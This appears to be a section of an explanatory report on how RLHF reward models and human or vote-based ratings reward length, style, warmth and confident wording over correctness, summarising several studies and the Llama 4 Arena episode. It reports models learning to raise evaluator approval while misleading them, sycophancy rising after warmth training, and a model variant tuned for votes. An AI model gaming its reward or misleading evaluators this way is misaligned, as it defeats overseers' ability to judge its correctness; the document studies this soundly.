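Early RLHF experiments showed how much of the reward a single surface feature, length, could account for. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets, then compared answers of similar length from before and after training to isolate reward gains that weren't due to length.

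| Source of the preferences | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of answers to general questions | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on technical answers | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Automatically generated preferences between chat replies | 59 → 94 | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. An automated judge preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 56% of the time on the general questions, compared with 58% for ordinary training. They didn't check facts, so we don't know whether the longer answers were less accurate. But the result suggests that a model can improve its ratings a good deal without learning anything about what makes an answer true.

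Reward models can also give higher scores for qualities that people don't favour. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared four reward models' choices with human judges' choices. For vagueness and for jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The models tended to score a string of general claims above a few specific ones. A company whose raters value precise wording could end up training its chatbot to be vague.

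Across the five features in the study, people tended to slightly prefer responses with less of a feature (correlation of −0.12), while reward models tended to score responses with more of it higher (+0.36). Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled as worse reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### More approval, but little more correctness

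*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human approval and correctness before and after training. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. For the questions, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each program, as a stand-in for human checking.

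Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the model had produced the work before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
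| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the second reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

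The experiment shows that people's judgements of correctness can stop tracking actual correctness once a model has trained on an approximation of those judgements. People judged correctness rather than style, so it doesn't show what would happen to scores for concision or actionability. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The time limits were also tight, and experts with more time might have caught more of the errors.

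### Training for a manner

Training meant to change only a model's manner can also change its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts, then trained five models to imitate the results. On ordinary test questions, the share of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, somewhat less than the 10 to 30 points given in the University of Oxford's news report on the study. It rose by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief.

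Except for the smallest, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they had apparently lost little knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations models are trained on, so training that strengthens one weakens the other. That would be a negative covariance between style and correctness.

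They also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the type of question, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can train for concision without losing accuracy, although the cold replies were also less emotional, so the result may not be due to concision. None of these models learned from ratings. They imitated examples, like the small models that learned ChatGPT's style, so the study shows how training for a style can affect accuracy, whether or not raters would have preferred that style.

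### A Llama tuned for votes

A well-known case of tuning for votes came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and the model appeared in second place on LMArena (now Arena). The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score of 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matchups and said Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

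The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Two versions of one model ranked 30 places apart, which shows how far tuning can change a ranking based on votes. This is evidence that votes can rise for reasons other than correctness. If only some developers tune for votes, the correlation between votes and accuracy across models will partly reflect which developers did. But these reports don't compare the factual accuracy of the two versions, so the experimental one may have been just as accurate as the released one, or more so.

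### Reward models that discount style

Style control removes the effect of measured style from a ranking after people have voted. Researchers have tried a similar correction in the reward model, before it is used to train a chatbot. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tested their method on RM-Bench, which pairs a better answer with a worse one and writes each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. They estimated how each pair in the training data affected the reward model's performance, reweighted the pairs, and retrained the model.

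| Which answer has the longer or more formatted style | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The worse answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Before the change, the reward model chose the worse answer more often than not when that answer had the richer style. Afterwards it usually chose the better answer in those cases, but it lost almost exactly as much accuracy as it gained there in cases where the better answer had the richer style. Overall accuracy was 66.9% before the change and 66.4% after.

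A rough calculation can separate the effects of substance and style if we assume that each pushes the scores apart by a fixed amount and that the remaining variation follows a bell curve. The first and last rows then imply that substance pushed the scores apart by 0.48 standard deviations and style by 0.67 before the change, and by 0.40 and 0.23 after it. The effect of style fell by about two-thirds, but the reward model became no better at recognising a good answer. Discounting style would still help where style is misleading, which may be more common once a chatbot has learned to exploit it. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test them, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

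Developers can also overcorrect for reward models' preference for longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems, then made the correct solution nearly three times as long. An older reward model became more likely to choose the correct solution. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove this preference, became less likely to choose it and sometimes favoured a concise wrong answer. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn to give shorter but less accurate answers.

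Confident wording had a similar effect. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores would discourage a chatbot from admitting doubt, even when doing so could warn readers about possible errors.

Fein and colleagues found a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to length, and removed it. They used the reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each of a new set of mathematics problems. The share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing a bias towards or away from length seems to do little for correctness if the reward model still can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

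### Rewarding correctness directly

When a program or an answer key can check an answer, the reward doesn't have to depend on human judgment. Wen and colleagues also trained versions of their models this way, rewarding only correct choices on the reading questions and programs that passed every test. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had under the original rewards.

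The reading model's reward depended only on which answer it chose, so its arguments were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Its answers had become more accurate but not more persuasive, so approval again failed to track correctness. A developer who looked only at ratings might have rejected the better model. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

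The programming results also show that a check needs to be thorough. Rewarding models for passing only the two simplest tests did little for correctness, but rewarding them for passing all the tests (about 34 per problem) improved it.

Many questions have no answer key, so the reward for answering them still has to come from raters. Giving raters sources and tools should make their ratings depend more on correctness. If this doubled the weight of correctness in the earlier example, so that $r = 2c + s$, the top tenth of answers would average 1.24 for correctness instead of 0.78. Adding a checked correctness score to an ordinary rating would have the same effect.

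How much the tools help raters depends on how raters use them. In a pilot for the programming experiment, evaluators could write and run their own tests to expose errors, but they wrote an average of only 2.4 per program and kept them simple. Wen and colleagues therefore chose two simple tests as the stand-in for human judgement. Evaluators' verdicts correlated with this stand-in at 0.59, nearly as strongly as with one another (0.63), but with true correctness at only 0.49.
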